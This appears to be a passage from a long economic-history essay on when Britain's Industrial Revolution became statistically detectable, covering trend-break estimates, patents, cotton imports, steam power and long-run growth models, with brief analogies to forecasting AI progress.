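The Black Death killed nearly half the population in 1348–52. Crafts and Mills estimate that it raised output per person by 36% but did not change the growth rate, so it was a level jump without a trend break. The other three dates are trend breaks. On these figures, growth in output per person did not pick up until half a century after the spinning jenny.

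The intervals for the growth rates are narrow, but they are calculated as if the break dates were certain. Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and his colleagues' account of British growth, then tried other years nearby and found that their own choices fitted best overall. They did not use an automatic search because they thought the methods for finding several breaks at once were still immature, especially for series in which one year's error carries over into the next. This is a reasonable precaution, but the account they started from describes the same figures that the model fits, so the dates were not chosen independently of the data. Crafts and Mills describe such models as primarily "descriptive devices".

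The dates also depend on which series one fits.

| Series | Breaks, apart from the Black Death | Growth a year in successive segments |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03%, 0.84%, 0.27%, 1.03% |
| Industrial output per person | 1663, 1822 | 0.15%, 0.63%, 1.62% |
| Total output | 1476, 1781 | −0.15%, 0.60%, 2.04% |
| Total industrial output | 1446, 1781 | −0.20%, 0.67%, 2.66% |

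The Industrial Revolution begins in 1781 when dated by total output and in 1822 when dated by output per head. The dates differ because population growth absorbed most of the early speed-up in output. Which date to use depends on whether the question is about the size of the economy or living standards.

Crafts and Mills found that a curve fitted total output and industrial output after 1781 better than a straight line did. On the curved trend, growth in total output rises to a peak of 2.27% a year in 1857 and then declines, while industrial growth peaks at 2.99% in 1842. The trend starts to curve in 1781, so growth changes gradually from then on instead of jumping from one steady rate to another.

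### The same figures without fixed segments

Crafts and Mills also estimated trends with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which needs no break dates. The filter draws a smooth curve that balances staying close to the data against changing slope as little as possible, and the researcher sets that balance with a smoothing parameter. Crafts and Mills used 10,000 instead of the 100 common for annual data, so their curve is unusually smooth.

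The smoothed trend has much the same shape as the segmented one. Growth per person stays near zero until the late seventeenth century, rises to a low positive rate, and climbs again in the nineteenth century. But the smoothed trend's standard errors are about 0.8 percentage points, larger than the change in growth at the 1822 break. By the usual two-standard-error rule, trend growth is never distinguishable from zero, even in the Victorian period, and no difference between periods is statistically significant.

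The segmented trend gives more precise estimates because it assumes constant growth between breaks, so all 115 years from 1707 to 1822 help estimate a single growth rate. The smoothed trend lets the growth rate change every year, so each year's estimate depends mainly on the years around it. Those estimates are imprecise because annual growth was erratic, with a variance between 35 and 250 times that of trend growth. For the peak growth rate of total output, the smoothed trend gives an interval of 0.81–4.01%, compared with 1.93–2.61% for the curved segmented trend.

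Crafts and Mills prefer the segmented version, partly because the smoothed one implies that even in the late nineteenth century nobody could have ruled out a return to stagnation. They are probably right that this is too pessimistic, but much of the segmented version's extra precision comes from assuming constant growth within each segment.

### Earlier and later dates

Changing the number of breaks a test allows can change the dates it produces. Greasley, Madsen and Wohar (2013), in *Long-run growth empirics and new challenges for unified theory*, compared productivity in thirteen countries, in eight of them over more than 500 years. For Britain, they extended Broadberry's series to 2011, allowed exactly two breaks, and estimated them at 1582 and 1853. Neither date falls in the classic period of the Industrial Revolution. Across the thirteen countries, the decisive shifts to higher productivity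 came in the twentieth century, mostly around the Second World War.

Crafts and Mills call this analysis of Britain superficial, and note that it was not the paper's main purpose and gave no growth rates for the three segments. With only two breaks in more than seven centuries, each has to represent several changes. Including the twentieth century also makes the acceleration around 1800 look smaller by comparison.

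Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoided the output estimates altogether and dated the start of productivity growth from wages and population. Their reasoning starts from the scarcity of land. When more people work the same land, each additional worker produces less and wages fall. After the Black Death, population fell and wages rose. From this episode, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in the workforce lowers wages by about 0.7%:

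log wage = constant − 0.7 × log workforce + log productivity

If productivity is constant, halving the workforce should raise wages by about 62%. If wages rise by more than that, productivity must have risen too. In the 1630s, England had almost the same combination of population and wages as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in over three centuries. Afterwards population and wages rose together, which is possible in this model only if productivity was growing.

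Bouscasse and colleagues searched for a break in productivity growth between 1550 and 1800 and found that the most likely date was 1600. In the simple version of their model, there is a 60% probability that the break came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. More elaborate versions strongly favour 1600. They fixed the later break at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, instead of searching for its date. Their results are therefore evidence of how much productivity growth rose in the early nineteenth century, but not of when it rose.

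The amount depends heavily on what else is in the model.

| Model | 1600–1800, per decade | From 1810, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 4% (2–9%) | 19% (17–22%) |
| Capital added | 3% (1–5%) | 16% (11–20%) |
| Capital added, and land becoming less important | 2% (1–4%) | 5% (3–8%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, and all three models give zero growth before 1600. The last row is the preferred version. Before steam, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal loosened that limit, so population growth pushed wages down less. In this version, the rise in wages therefore implies less productivity growth. The estimate of annual growth after 1810 drops from about 1.8% to 0.5%, and its interval overlaps with the one for the years before 1810.

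Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether the escape from land counts as productivity growth depends on how detailed the model is. Their estimates changed as the model developed. In an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), they estimated that productivity grew 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and then accelerated rapidly. In their 2023 draft, the estimates are 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. The starting date stayed at 1600, but the later acceleration shrank.

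Productivity growth starting in 1600 does not contradict Crafts and Mills's break in 1663, because productivity can grow for decades before income per head does. According to Broadberry, output per person stayed flat until about 1650 while the population recovered, and began to rise once population growth stopped. But the evidence for 1600 depends on the wages of unskilled building workers and on the assumption that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. Bouscasse and colleagues obtained similar results with several other wage series, but if wages moved closer to the value of labour as the market became freer, this would appear in the model as productivity growth.

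### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

All these tests depend on an assumption about what happens after an unusually good or bad year. Suppose a failed harvest leaves output 5% below its trend. In a trend-stationary series, output returns to that trend within a few years. In a difference-stationary series, also said to have a "unit root", the loss is permanent because growth continues at its usual average rate from the lower level.

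In the 1990s, a dispute about how to define the Industrial Revolution centred on this distinction. *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution* (Greasley and Oxley, 1997) traces the dispute to 1989 work by Crafts, Leybourne and Mills, which argued that industrial output from 1700 to 1913 did not follow a fixed straight trend. *Structural change and unit root testing* (Greasley and Oxley, 1994) found that the series as a whole looked difference-stationary, but that shocks had lasting effects from 1780 to 1851 and faded before and after. Greasley and Oxley proposed this as the mark of the Industrial Revolution. Their *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production* (1996) used a different measure and again found that shocks were highly persistent during the Industrial Revolution, and less so in the twentieth century.

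The proposal makes some economic sense. A bad harvest is over in a year, but people don't forget how to build a spinning machine, so we would expect inventions to have lasting effects. Crafts and Mills nevertheless rejected the proposal in 1994. They thought the proper criterion for an industrial revolution was a large rise in trend growth, however shocks behaved. They also argued that Greasley and Oxley had tested permanent shocks against the wrong alternative, a straight-line trend. If the true trend is curved, output will stay above or below a straight line for decades, and these long departures look like permanent shocks. When Crafts and Mills used a curved trend instead, they could reject the unit root.

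Their 2017 study repeats the exercise with the newer data. The Dickey-Fuller test checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that shocks are permanent. Industrial output in 1782–1851, measured against a straight trend, does not contradict it (p = 0.22), which agrees with Greasley and Oxley. For 1782–1913, the result is borderline with a straight trend (p = 0.06), but the test clearly rejects the hypothesis with a cubic curve. That rejection is less decisive than it seems, because a curve that follows the data more closely also makes departures from it look briefer.

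A stronger objection to Greasley and Oxley's definition is that Crafts and Mills also could not reject permanent shocks for industrial output before the mid-fifteenth century. If permanent shocks also occurred three centuries before the first factories, they cannot distinguish the Industrial Revolution from earlier periods. But both results come from periods of roughly 70 to 120 years, and in samples that short the test often fails to reject permanence even when shocks do fade.

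Breaks and permanent shocks are also easy to mistake for each other. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, explain that occasional trend breaks bias standard tests towards finding a unit root, which implies that shocks are permanent. For example, when Crafts and Mills tested output per person from 1663 to 1913 as one stretch, they found no evidence that shocks fade (p = 0.92). When they allowed for the breaks in 1707 and 1822, they could reject permanent shocks in every segment. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a run of lucky permanent shocks can look just like a new trend. Tests for breaks therefore depend on assumptions about how long shocks last, and vice versa.

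### How long a break takes to show

How soon anyone could notice a break depends largely on how long shocks persist. Suppose an observer knows the old trend exactly and knows when to start watching. The annual growth rate then rises by 0.76 percentage points, as Crafts and Mills estimate it did after 1822. Each year also brings a new random shock of about 3%. The observer announces a break once the measured rise reaches two standard errors, so the standard error must fall to 0.38 points.

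If shocks fade at once, the observer can fit a new line through the n years since the break. The standard error of its slope is approximately

3 × √(12/n³)

This falls quickly, from 0.93 points after five years to 0.38 after about nine, because a lasting difference in growth accumulates while the shocks do not. After nine years, output is nearly 7% above the old path, which is easy to detect when a typical shock is 3%.

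If shocks are permanent, they accumulate too. The best the observer can do is average the growth rates of the n years, and the standard error of that average is

3/√n

This is still 1.0 after nine years and takes about 62 years to fall to 0.38. The same change in growth in 1822 would have become visible around 1831 in one case and around 1884 in the other.

British output fell between these extremes. In Crafts and Mills's model of output per person, 53% of one year's departure from the trend carries over directly into the next year and another 16% reappears two years after that, so nearly half of a shock is gone after one year, but almost a third of it is still there after three. The typical new shock was 5.5%, larger than the 3% assumed above, though this is an average over more than six centuries and the later years were calmer. The same rule gives these waiting times:

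| Behaviour of shocks | New shocks of 3% | New shocks of 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fade at once | 9 years | 14 years |
| Fade as in Crafts and Mills's model | 14 years | 24 years |
| Permanent | 62 years | over 200 years |

These figures are optimistic because the true rise at the stated time is exactly two standard errors, so random error will push the estimate below the threshold half the time. To have about five chances in six of detecting the break, the rise has to be three standard errors. With 3% shocks, that takes 12 years if the shocks fade at once and 140 years if they are permanent. Someone who also had to estimate the old trend, or search for the date of the break, would need longer still. The same uncertainty about whether shocks last applies to a speed-up in AI, since a model that beats the trend may reflect a lasting gain or may only have arrived early.

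### Why the latest years are the least certain

A trend estimate at either end of a series has data on only one side, and the standard errors of Crafts and Mills's smoothed trends rise rapidly there. Crafts and Mills limit their graphs of trend growth to 1300–1900, although the series runs from 1270 to 1913.

*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) measures this effect in modern American data. It uses the productivity figures as officials published them at each date to estimate how uncertainty about one year's trend shrinks as information comes in. It measures the effect of revisions separately from the effect of data for later years.

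| Share of the original uncertainty remaining | TFP | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Once all revisions for the year are in | 78% | 67% |
| After 12 more years of data | 36% | 26% |

Later years contributed more than the revisions did. The percentages refer to the variance of the estimate, so the standard errors, which are the square root of the variance, were still 60% and 51% of their original size after those 12 years. Trend estimates made at the time also tended to be late to reflect turning points, most clearly around 2001, when American productivity growth began to slow. This delay is expected from a cautious method, which counts the first weak years after a boom as mostly noise and lowers the trend estimate only when more weak years follow.

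A well-estimated trend may still be a poor forecast. In *Trend TFP Growth in the United States*, Crafts and Mills found that trend growth in total factor productivity (TFP) had declined steadily from 1.5% to 1.0% a year over half a century, but that recent trends were not a good guide to medium-term growth.

Even estimates for a single past year can change long afterwards. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates how fast productivity would have grown without booms and recessions. Goto and colleagues show that its estimate for 2010 began at 1.2%, fell to 0.6%, and then jumped to 3.0% in March 2021. The official figure for actual productivity growth in 2010 stayed near 3% throughout. The estimate jumped because the Office changed its view of how much of that growth was a temporary effect of the business cycle.

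## Patents, occupations and testimony from the time

Crafts and Mills date the start of faster growth in British output per head to 1822. The number of patents had started to climb more than sixty years earlier, and imports of raw cotton about forty years earlier. An observer at the time could have used these early signs only with access to the records and some idea of how much of the economy they represented.

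### Patents and cotton imports

The Crown granted an average of seven patents a year until the 1750s and about 500 a year by the 1840s, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where British economists explain their research. Later historians cite Sullivan (1989), *England's Age of invention*, on this acceleration. The usual date for the break is 1757, when growth in patenting rose from 0.54% to 3.63% a year, cutting the doubling time from about 130 years to 19.

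A single break in the growth rate does not explain the whole rise in patenting. Growing at 3.63% a year from seven patents in 1757, patenting would have reached only about 160 a year by 1845, or about 230 if it had started at ten. Growth must have sped up again later, or patenting must have jumped to a higher level at some point.

The break in patenting is much earlier and sharper than any in the output figures. In *The Revolution of Ideas*, Sullivan (1990) found that patenting also increased in industries not usually associated with new technology, and concluded that there was probably no leading sector. This fits poorly with the Crafts-Harley view that only a handful of industries changed quickly.

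But a count of patents gives Watt's steam engine the same weight as a useless gadget. Counts of discoveries made with AI have the same weakness. Sullivan thought the cost of a patent, which was more than an average household's yearly income, would have deterred people with worthless ideas. Nuvolari and Tartari (2011), in *Bennet Woodcroft and the value of English patents, 1617–1841*, think this too optimistic, because the patent offices registered inventions without examining them. In a sample they cite of 2,010 steam patents from the nineteenth century, 18% were for perpetual motion or other impossible machines. Many good inventions were also never patented. Only about 12% of the British inventions at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had a patent, and the share ranged from 2% in paper and printing to 30% in manufacturing machinery.

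Nuvolari and Tartari therefore weighted each patent by how often the engineering and legal literature of the time had mentioned it, using an index that the patent official Bennet Woodcroft published in 1855. They divided each score by the average for patents of the same period, because more journals existed to mention later patents. Half of the top 0.5% of patents from 1702–1841 had appeared by 1794, but half of all patents had appeared only by 1823. Three industries accounted for 51% of the top patents, compared with 34% of all patents. In their interpretation, this reconciles the patents with the Crafts-Harley view, because a cluster of major inventions came first, in few industries, and productivity rose later, once many small improvements had made those inventions worth using.

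Ten years later, Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021) rescored 13,070 patents in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, adding modern histories of technology and biographical dictionaries to Woodcroft's index. They found no particular clustering in time among major inventions, only among minor ones. The earlier dates were already weak evidence of a burst. If top patents had arrived at a steady rate, half would have come by about 1771. The actual halfway date was 1794, so they became somewhat more frequent, but far less so than patents in general. The break in the raw count therefore seems to reflect more people making and protecting small improvements, which may matter more for productivity than a few major inventions.

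If patents arrived independently of one another at about seven a year, an observer who knew the old trend and kept a tally from 1757 could have noticed the change after about 12 years. The running total would have exceeded the old trend by two standard deviations in 1769, the year of Watt's patent. In practice it would have taken longer, since minor inventions seem to have risen and fallen with the state of business. But nobody could have kept such a tally, because inventors could file their descriptions in any of three London offices, none of which had a proper catalogue, and patent agents began to compile lists only in the early 1830s.

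Cotton was much easier to follow, because all of it came from abroad and customs officers weighed it at the ports. Edward Baines collected their figures in *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835). Imports averaged under 7 million lb a year in the late 1770s, grew about 14% a year to 31 million in 1790, and reached about 100 million in 1815. The upturn came some 25 years after the one in patents, but anyone with access to the customs ledgers could have seen it within a few years. The ledgers could not show how much cotton mattered to the economy as a whole.

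### Why steam hardly appears in the totals

Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and the steam engine has been a symbol of the Industrial Revolution ever since. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to growth in output per worker. The first part of the estimate is the growth of steam horsepower per worker multiplied by the share of national income from steam engines. For 1760–1800 this is 4.3% × 0.1%, or about 0.004 percentage points a year. The second part is the saving from cheaper steam power, which was 0.2% of national income over those forty years, or another 0.005 points a year.

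| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of steam horsepower per worker, a year | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Steam engines' share of national income | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Points added to growth by stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Points added by railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Total from steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

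The top row shows that steam power spread at much the same pace for 150 years, yet the contribution of stationary engines grew fourteenfold as their share of national income rose. An observer would have found little sign of a break in the spread of steam, and would not have seen its effect on national output until the railways.

These numbers are rough. There are few records of engines between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when the first returns under the Factory Acts appeared. For 1800–30 the cost data imply that steam technology got worse, so Crafts assumed no change. The estimated peak has also shifted a little. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), places it about a hundred years after Watt's invention, but Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, give nearly equal rates of 0.30 points a year for 1830–70 and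 0.31 for 1870–1910, so there is hardly a peak. In every version, the contribution before 1830 is tiny.

Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, quotes an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that without Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower, equal to about one month's growth at the time. Steam's small share of income only partly explains this, because steam already supplied about a fifth of Britain's mechanical power in 1800. The rest of the explanation is that water power remained cheaper for most textile mills until the 1830s, and the famous spinning machines had been developed for other kinds of power. Early engines also burned a lot of coal. Watt's design cut the coal needed per unit of work by nearly three-fifths, and high-pressure engines cut it by three-fifths again, but textile mills could not use high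 pressure economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s.

Water power eventually stopped being a sufficient alternative to steam. In 1870 Britain used about nine times as much steam power as water power, and it is hard to see how its rivers could have supplied that much more. Growth accounting measures what a technology adds in a given period, not how far growth could have gone without it. For steam in 1800, the two were very different.

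Even if new technology contributed little to total growth, it could have contributed much of the increase in growth. Crafts estimated that output per worker grew 0.78% a year in 1780–1860, a little under half a percentage point faster than in the previous eighty years. Cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways together contributed 0.46 points, roughly the whole increase. He concluded that new technology could still be responsible for the acceleration, and these figures are consistent with that. But an average over eighty years cannot show whether the acceleration was sudden. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the money invested in those industries would not have earned much elsewhere.

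### When workers moved into industry

Industry's share of the British workforce rose from just under 20% in 1381 to about 46% in 1851, and a little over half of that rise happened before the spinning jenny. *When did Britain industrialise?* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2013) found that by 1759 industry had 34% of the workforce and farming had 37%. For most of the twentieth century, historians had assumed that workers left the land for industry during the Industrial Revolution.

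Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, puts the shift earlier still. By his estimates, 30% of working men were in manufacturing, building and utilities in 1601 and 43% in 1701, after which the share stayed almost flat until 1900. The share was 16% in France at the beginning of the eighteenth century.

The two reconstructions disagree about the century after 1750, when industry's share rises by 12 points in one and barely moves in the other. Part of the reason is that Shaw-Taylor counts only men. The estimate for 1759 also involves a good deal of guesswork, which *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011), an earlier draft, explains openly. The estimate starts from a table of families by occupation that Joseph Massie drew up in 1760 for a campaign against the sugar planters. Such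 tables list many men only as "labourers". In 1985 Crafts assigned all of them to farming, but Broadberry and colleagues assigned 36% to industry, a ratio they took from military surveys of Coventry, Rutland and one district of Suffolk in 1522. They also assumed that women did 30% of all the work, and that women's work was divided among sectors as it was in 1813–20. Some of the early industrialisation in these figures therefore comes from how labourers were classified, but Shaw-Taylor's estimates, which use other records, show early industrialisation even more strongly.

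This evidence rules out a rapid move of workers into industry between 1760 and 1850 as part of a sudden change. But it also leaves more of industry's growth to be explained by output per worker, so any sudden change would have to be found there. Shaw-Taylor distinguishes a labour-intensive industrialisation, from about 1550 to 1700, in which more and more men worked with hand tools, from a technology-intensive one after 1750, in which machines let each worker make more. Employment shares are a good measure of the first but almost useless for the second. For example, the share of men working in textiles fell in the eighteenth century, even as the industry was becoming the most famous in the world.

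Much industry also moved between regions, which the national average does not show. Norfolk was the most industrial county in 1700, with about 60% of its men in manufacturing and related trades. Over the following century, much of the south and east lost industry as cloth-making moved to the coalfields of Lancashire and Yorkshire. People in Norwich and Manchester would therefore have given opposite but accurate accounts of the same decades.

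### What people noticed at the time

Adam Smith discussed this difficulty in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that national progress is often so gradual that people cannot notice it over short periods, and that because some trades and districts decline even in good times, people suspect that the whole country is decaying. He advised comparing dates far apart. Smith noticed technical progress, remarking that a watch movement that cost twenty pounds in the mid-seventeenth century might now cost twenty shillings. But his main example of productivity was the division of labour among pin-makers, and he said almost nothing about the new cotton machinery, which was only a few years old.

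He also professed "no great faith in political arithmetic", as people then called statistics. He had reason, because even well-informed people did not know whether the population was rising or falling, let alone output per head. Parliament had rejected a census in 1753. In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price argued that the population had fallen by about a quarter since 1688. Other writers disputed this, and by modern estimates the population had grown by roughly two-fifths.

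Thomas Malthus published his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, arguing that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply and drag wages back down. This described earlier centuries fairly well but failed as a forecast, since Britain was about to support a rapidly growing population without a collapse in living standards. In his *Principles* (1817), David Ricardo likewise expected the rising cost of food to squeeze profits until growth stopped, though he thought this was a long way off. In 1821 he added a chapter on whether machines could harm workers, but he did not suggest that they might lift the economy to a faster rate of growth.

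Patrick Colquhoun, a former Glasgow merchant who became a London magistrate and compiler of statistics, was far more impressed. Writing in 1814, he said that the progress of British manufactures over thirty years "exceeds all credibility", and credited steam engines and textile machinery. His account and the economists' both fit the modern estimates, because he was describing particular industries while they were describing the whole economy, where output per head was growing by only a few tenths of a percent a year. The economists' mistake was to assume that growth in the whole economy would remain that slow.

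Around 1800, French writers began to compare changes in industry with their own political revolution. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui used *révolution industrielle* for what the steam engine and the spinning machine had done to England. Friedrich Engels, who had lived in Manchester, used the term in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). It became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's Oxford lectures were published in 1884. Toynbee had some figures, mainly for population, which by his account had never grown more than 3% in a decade before 1751 but grew 18% between 1811 and 1821. Blanqui, Engels and Toynbee all inferred a revolution from machines, factory towns and growing populations, without yearly figures for national output.

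### An analyst in 1790, 1815 and 1835

Before 1801 the government's best regular figures were by-products of taxation, above all those from the excise and from customs ledgers that went back to 1696. The census of 1801 counted people and sorted them into three broad occupational classes. It also collected totals of baptisms and burials from parish registers, which provided evidence about the previous century. The Board of Trade set up a statistical department in 1832.

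| | 1790 | 1815 | 1835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Rival guesses | Censuses of 1801 and 1811 | Four censuses |
| Occupations and incomes | Tables by Gregory King (1696) and Massie (1760) | Colquhoun's tables; income tax returns | Fuller occupations in the 1831 census; no income tax since 1816 |
| Raw cotton imports | 31 million lb | about 100 million lb | over 300 million lb |
| Steam power | No national count | No national count | Local counts; first factory returns three years away |
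| Patents | Papers in three offices | Selections in technical journals | First lists by patent agents |

An analyst in 1790 could reasonably have reported a trend break in cotton, since a decade of growth at 14% a year is too long to be a lucky run or a one-time jump. The analyst would have had no basis for reporting one in the economy as a whole. Even if cotton had made up 2% of the economy, its growth would have added only 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, and the analyst could not have said whether the population was growing. A forecast that other industries would follow cotton would have been a guess.

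By 1815 two censuses had settled the population question, showing an increase of about 14% in ten years. Since people had not become 14% poorer, total output must have been growing by something like 1% a year or more. An analyst still could not tell whether output per head was rising. King had put England's national income in 1688 at about £43 million, and Colquhoun put that of Britain and Ireland in 1812 at about £430 million. This tenfold increase reflects a larger territory, more people and wartime prices, as well as whatever real growth there was. Twenty years of war with France had also distorted trade, taxes and food prices. A cautious report would have said that cotton's growth had lasted, that the country was supporting many more people, and that the other questions could not be answered until peacetime.

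By 1835 there had been twenty years of peace. Population had grown by more than half since 1801, and cotton imports were more than sixty times what they had been in the early 1770s. An analyst could have said with some confidence that Malthus's limit was not binding in the way he had expected, and that total output had been growing at about 1.5% a year or faster for a generation. Output per head was still a matter of opinion. The break that Crafts and Mills place in 1822 was 13 years old, and an analyst would have needed about 14 years to detect it, even with a perfect annual series of output and fairly calm years. No such series existed in 1835, and steam's largest contribution to growth was still at least fifteen years away.

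## What growth models and past technologies imply about sudden change

An analyst in 1835 who lacked the figures to detect a break in growth could still have tried to forecast one, but would have needed a theory of how growth changes over the very long run. People still disagree about which theory is right. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. The hyperbolic view is that growth speeds up continuously because a larger economy produces more new ideas. The researcher Ben Garfinkel leans towards treating the Industrial Revolution as a one-off change with its own causes. These views imply different warning signs before an AI takeoff.

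### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output since two million BC as a handful of "modes", each with a fixed doubling time. In the simplest version the modes just add up:

output = c₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Each d is a doubling time and each c a starting size. A fast mode can exist for a long time before it is large enough to affect the total. The version Hanson prefers, from a revision in 2000, combines an old and a new mode using an extra number, p:

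output = (old^p + new^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is a plain sum. The economy switches to the faster mode abruptly when p is large and slowly when p is near zero.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | p for the change to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. In Hanson's fit, industry has a very low p, so its weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%. It passed 10% around 1806, and the transition was only half complete in 2020. If the two modes were simply added together, the same rise would take 40 years. Separate growth modes are therefore compatible with a gradual Industrial Revolution.

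Each mode of growth was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next one follows the pattern, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought such a change likely within a century. Three changes are a small basis for that forecast, and one of them is the step from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. This version predicted 22-fold growth over the next century, but actual growth was 37-fold. It gave a new doubling time of 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and put the changeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than dates.

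### Growth that speeds up with size

In hyperbolic growth, output Y follows the equation

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

If output Y has a proportional growth rate of aY^b, growth is exponential when b is zero. When b is above zero, the growth rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. T years before that date, the growth rate is 1/(bT).

The usual justification is that one person can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it to 4. Investment then quadruples too, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard growth models avoid this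 acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

A smooth process of this kind can easily look like a break. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose b is 0.5 and output would become infinite in 2050.

| Year | Years left | Growth a year | Output (1050 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1050 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 1550 | 500 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 1750 | 300 | 0.7% | 11 |
| 1850 | 200 | 1% | 25 |
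| 1950 | 100 | 2% | 100 |
| 2000 | 50 | 4% | 400 |

A historian with the figures for 1050 to 1950 fits two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, joined at the break that minimizes the largest error. That break comes √(1000 × 100), or 316, years before the limit, in 1734. Growth appears to triple there, from 0.34% to 1.06% a year. The fitted lines are never more than 18% away from the true curve, and pre-modern estimates of output are much less accurate than that. Extending the data to 2000 moves the break to √(1000 × 50), or 224, years before the limit, so the historian would now date the revolution to 1826, even though the figures for earlier years are the same.

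No real economy can produce infinite output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes a similar case in shipbuilding. The size of British warships followed a hyperbola that pointed to arbitrarily large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Roodman reads the infinities as a sign that a model has left the range in which it works, since real inventions take time to spread. Output could still become very large before the model stopped working.

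### How surprising the Industrial Revolution was

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the hyperbolic equation. In rough form:

growth rate = aY^b + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady wear or improvement. Each shock changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman put b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Chance has a large effect on timing over longer periods. Among twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one took off by 3000 BC and others had not taken off by AD 5000.

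To see whether the Industrial Revolution could be such a chance event, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each forecast used the data up to the previous date. If the model were right, three results in a row this high would occur somewhere among Roodman's 14 dates only about 1% of the time. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past, and that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

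Someone running this test in 1820, with perfect data, would have seen one mildly unusual result. The pattern became convincing only with the next two dates, 50 and 93 years later. The answer can also depend on how surprise is measured. AI Impacts very crudely compared world output with its doubling time and found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend.

### Garfinkel's objection and Christiano's reply

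Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the pre-modern data are too poor to support the hyperbolic view. Kremer's 1993 paper, the classic statement of that view, relied on figures for 10,000–400 BC that seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel estimated b from population data up to 1700, the interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Because that includes zero, the data cannot rule out plain exponential growth before the Industrial Revolution. Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly argues against b = 1, Kremer's value, when any b above zero leads to infinity. But the interval is also too wide to show whether b is above zero.

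Garfinkel prefers to think of the Industrial Revolution as a phase change, a passage lasting a few centuries from one kind of economy to another. It can be written as

growth rate = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) × S(t)

where S rises once from 0 to 1. In the discussion of the post, Garfinkel lists what changed. Before, most people farmed, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, goods and news travelled no faster than wind or horses, and organised research hardly existed. One account he cites, by the historian Robert Allen, connects several of these. Trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines led to more invention.

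Christiano, who devised the doubling test for takeoff, accepted that the population figures for AD 1–1500 are very unreliable. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. It clearly grew far less, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much more plausible. An error of a factor of two or so in one ancient population estimate could therefore create or remove the evidence of acceleration.

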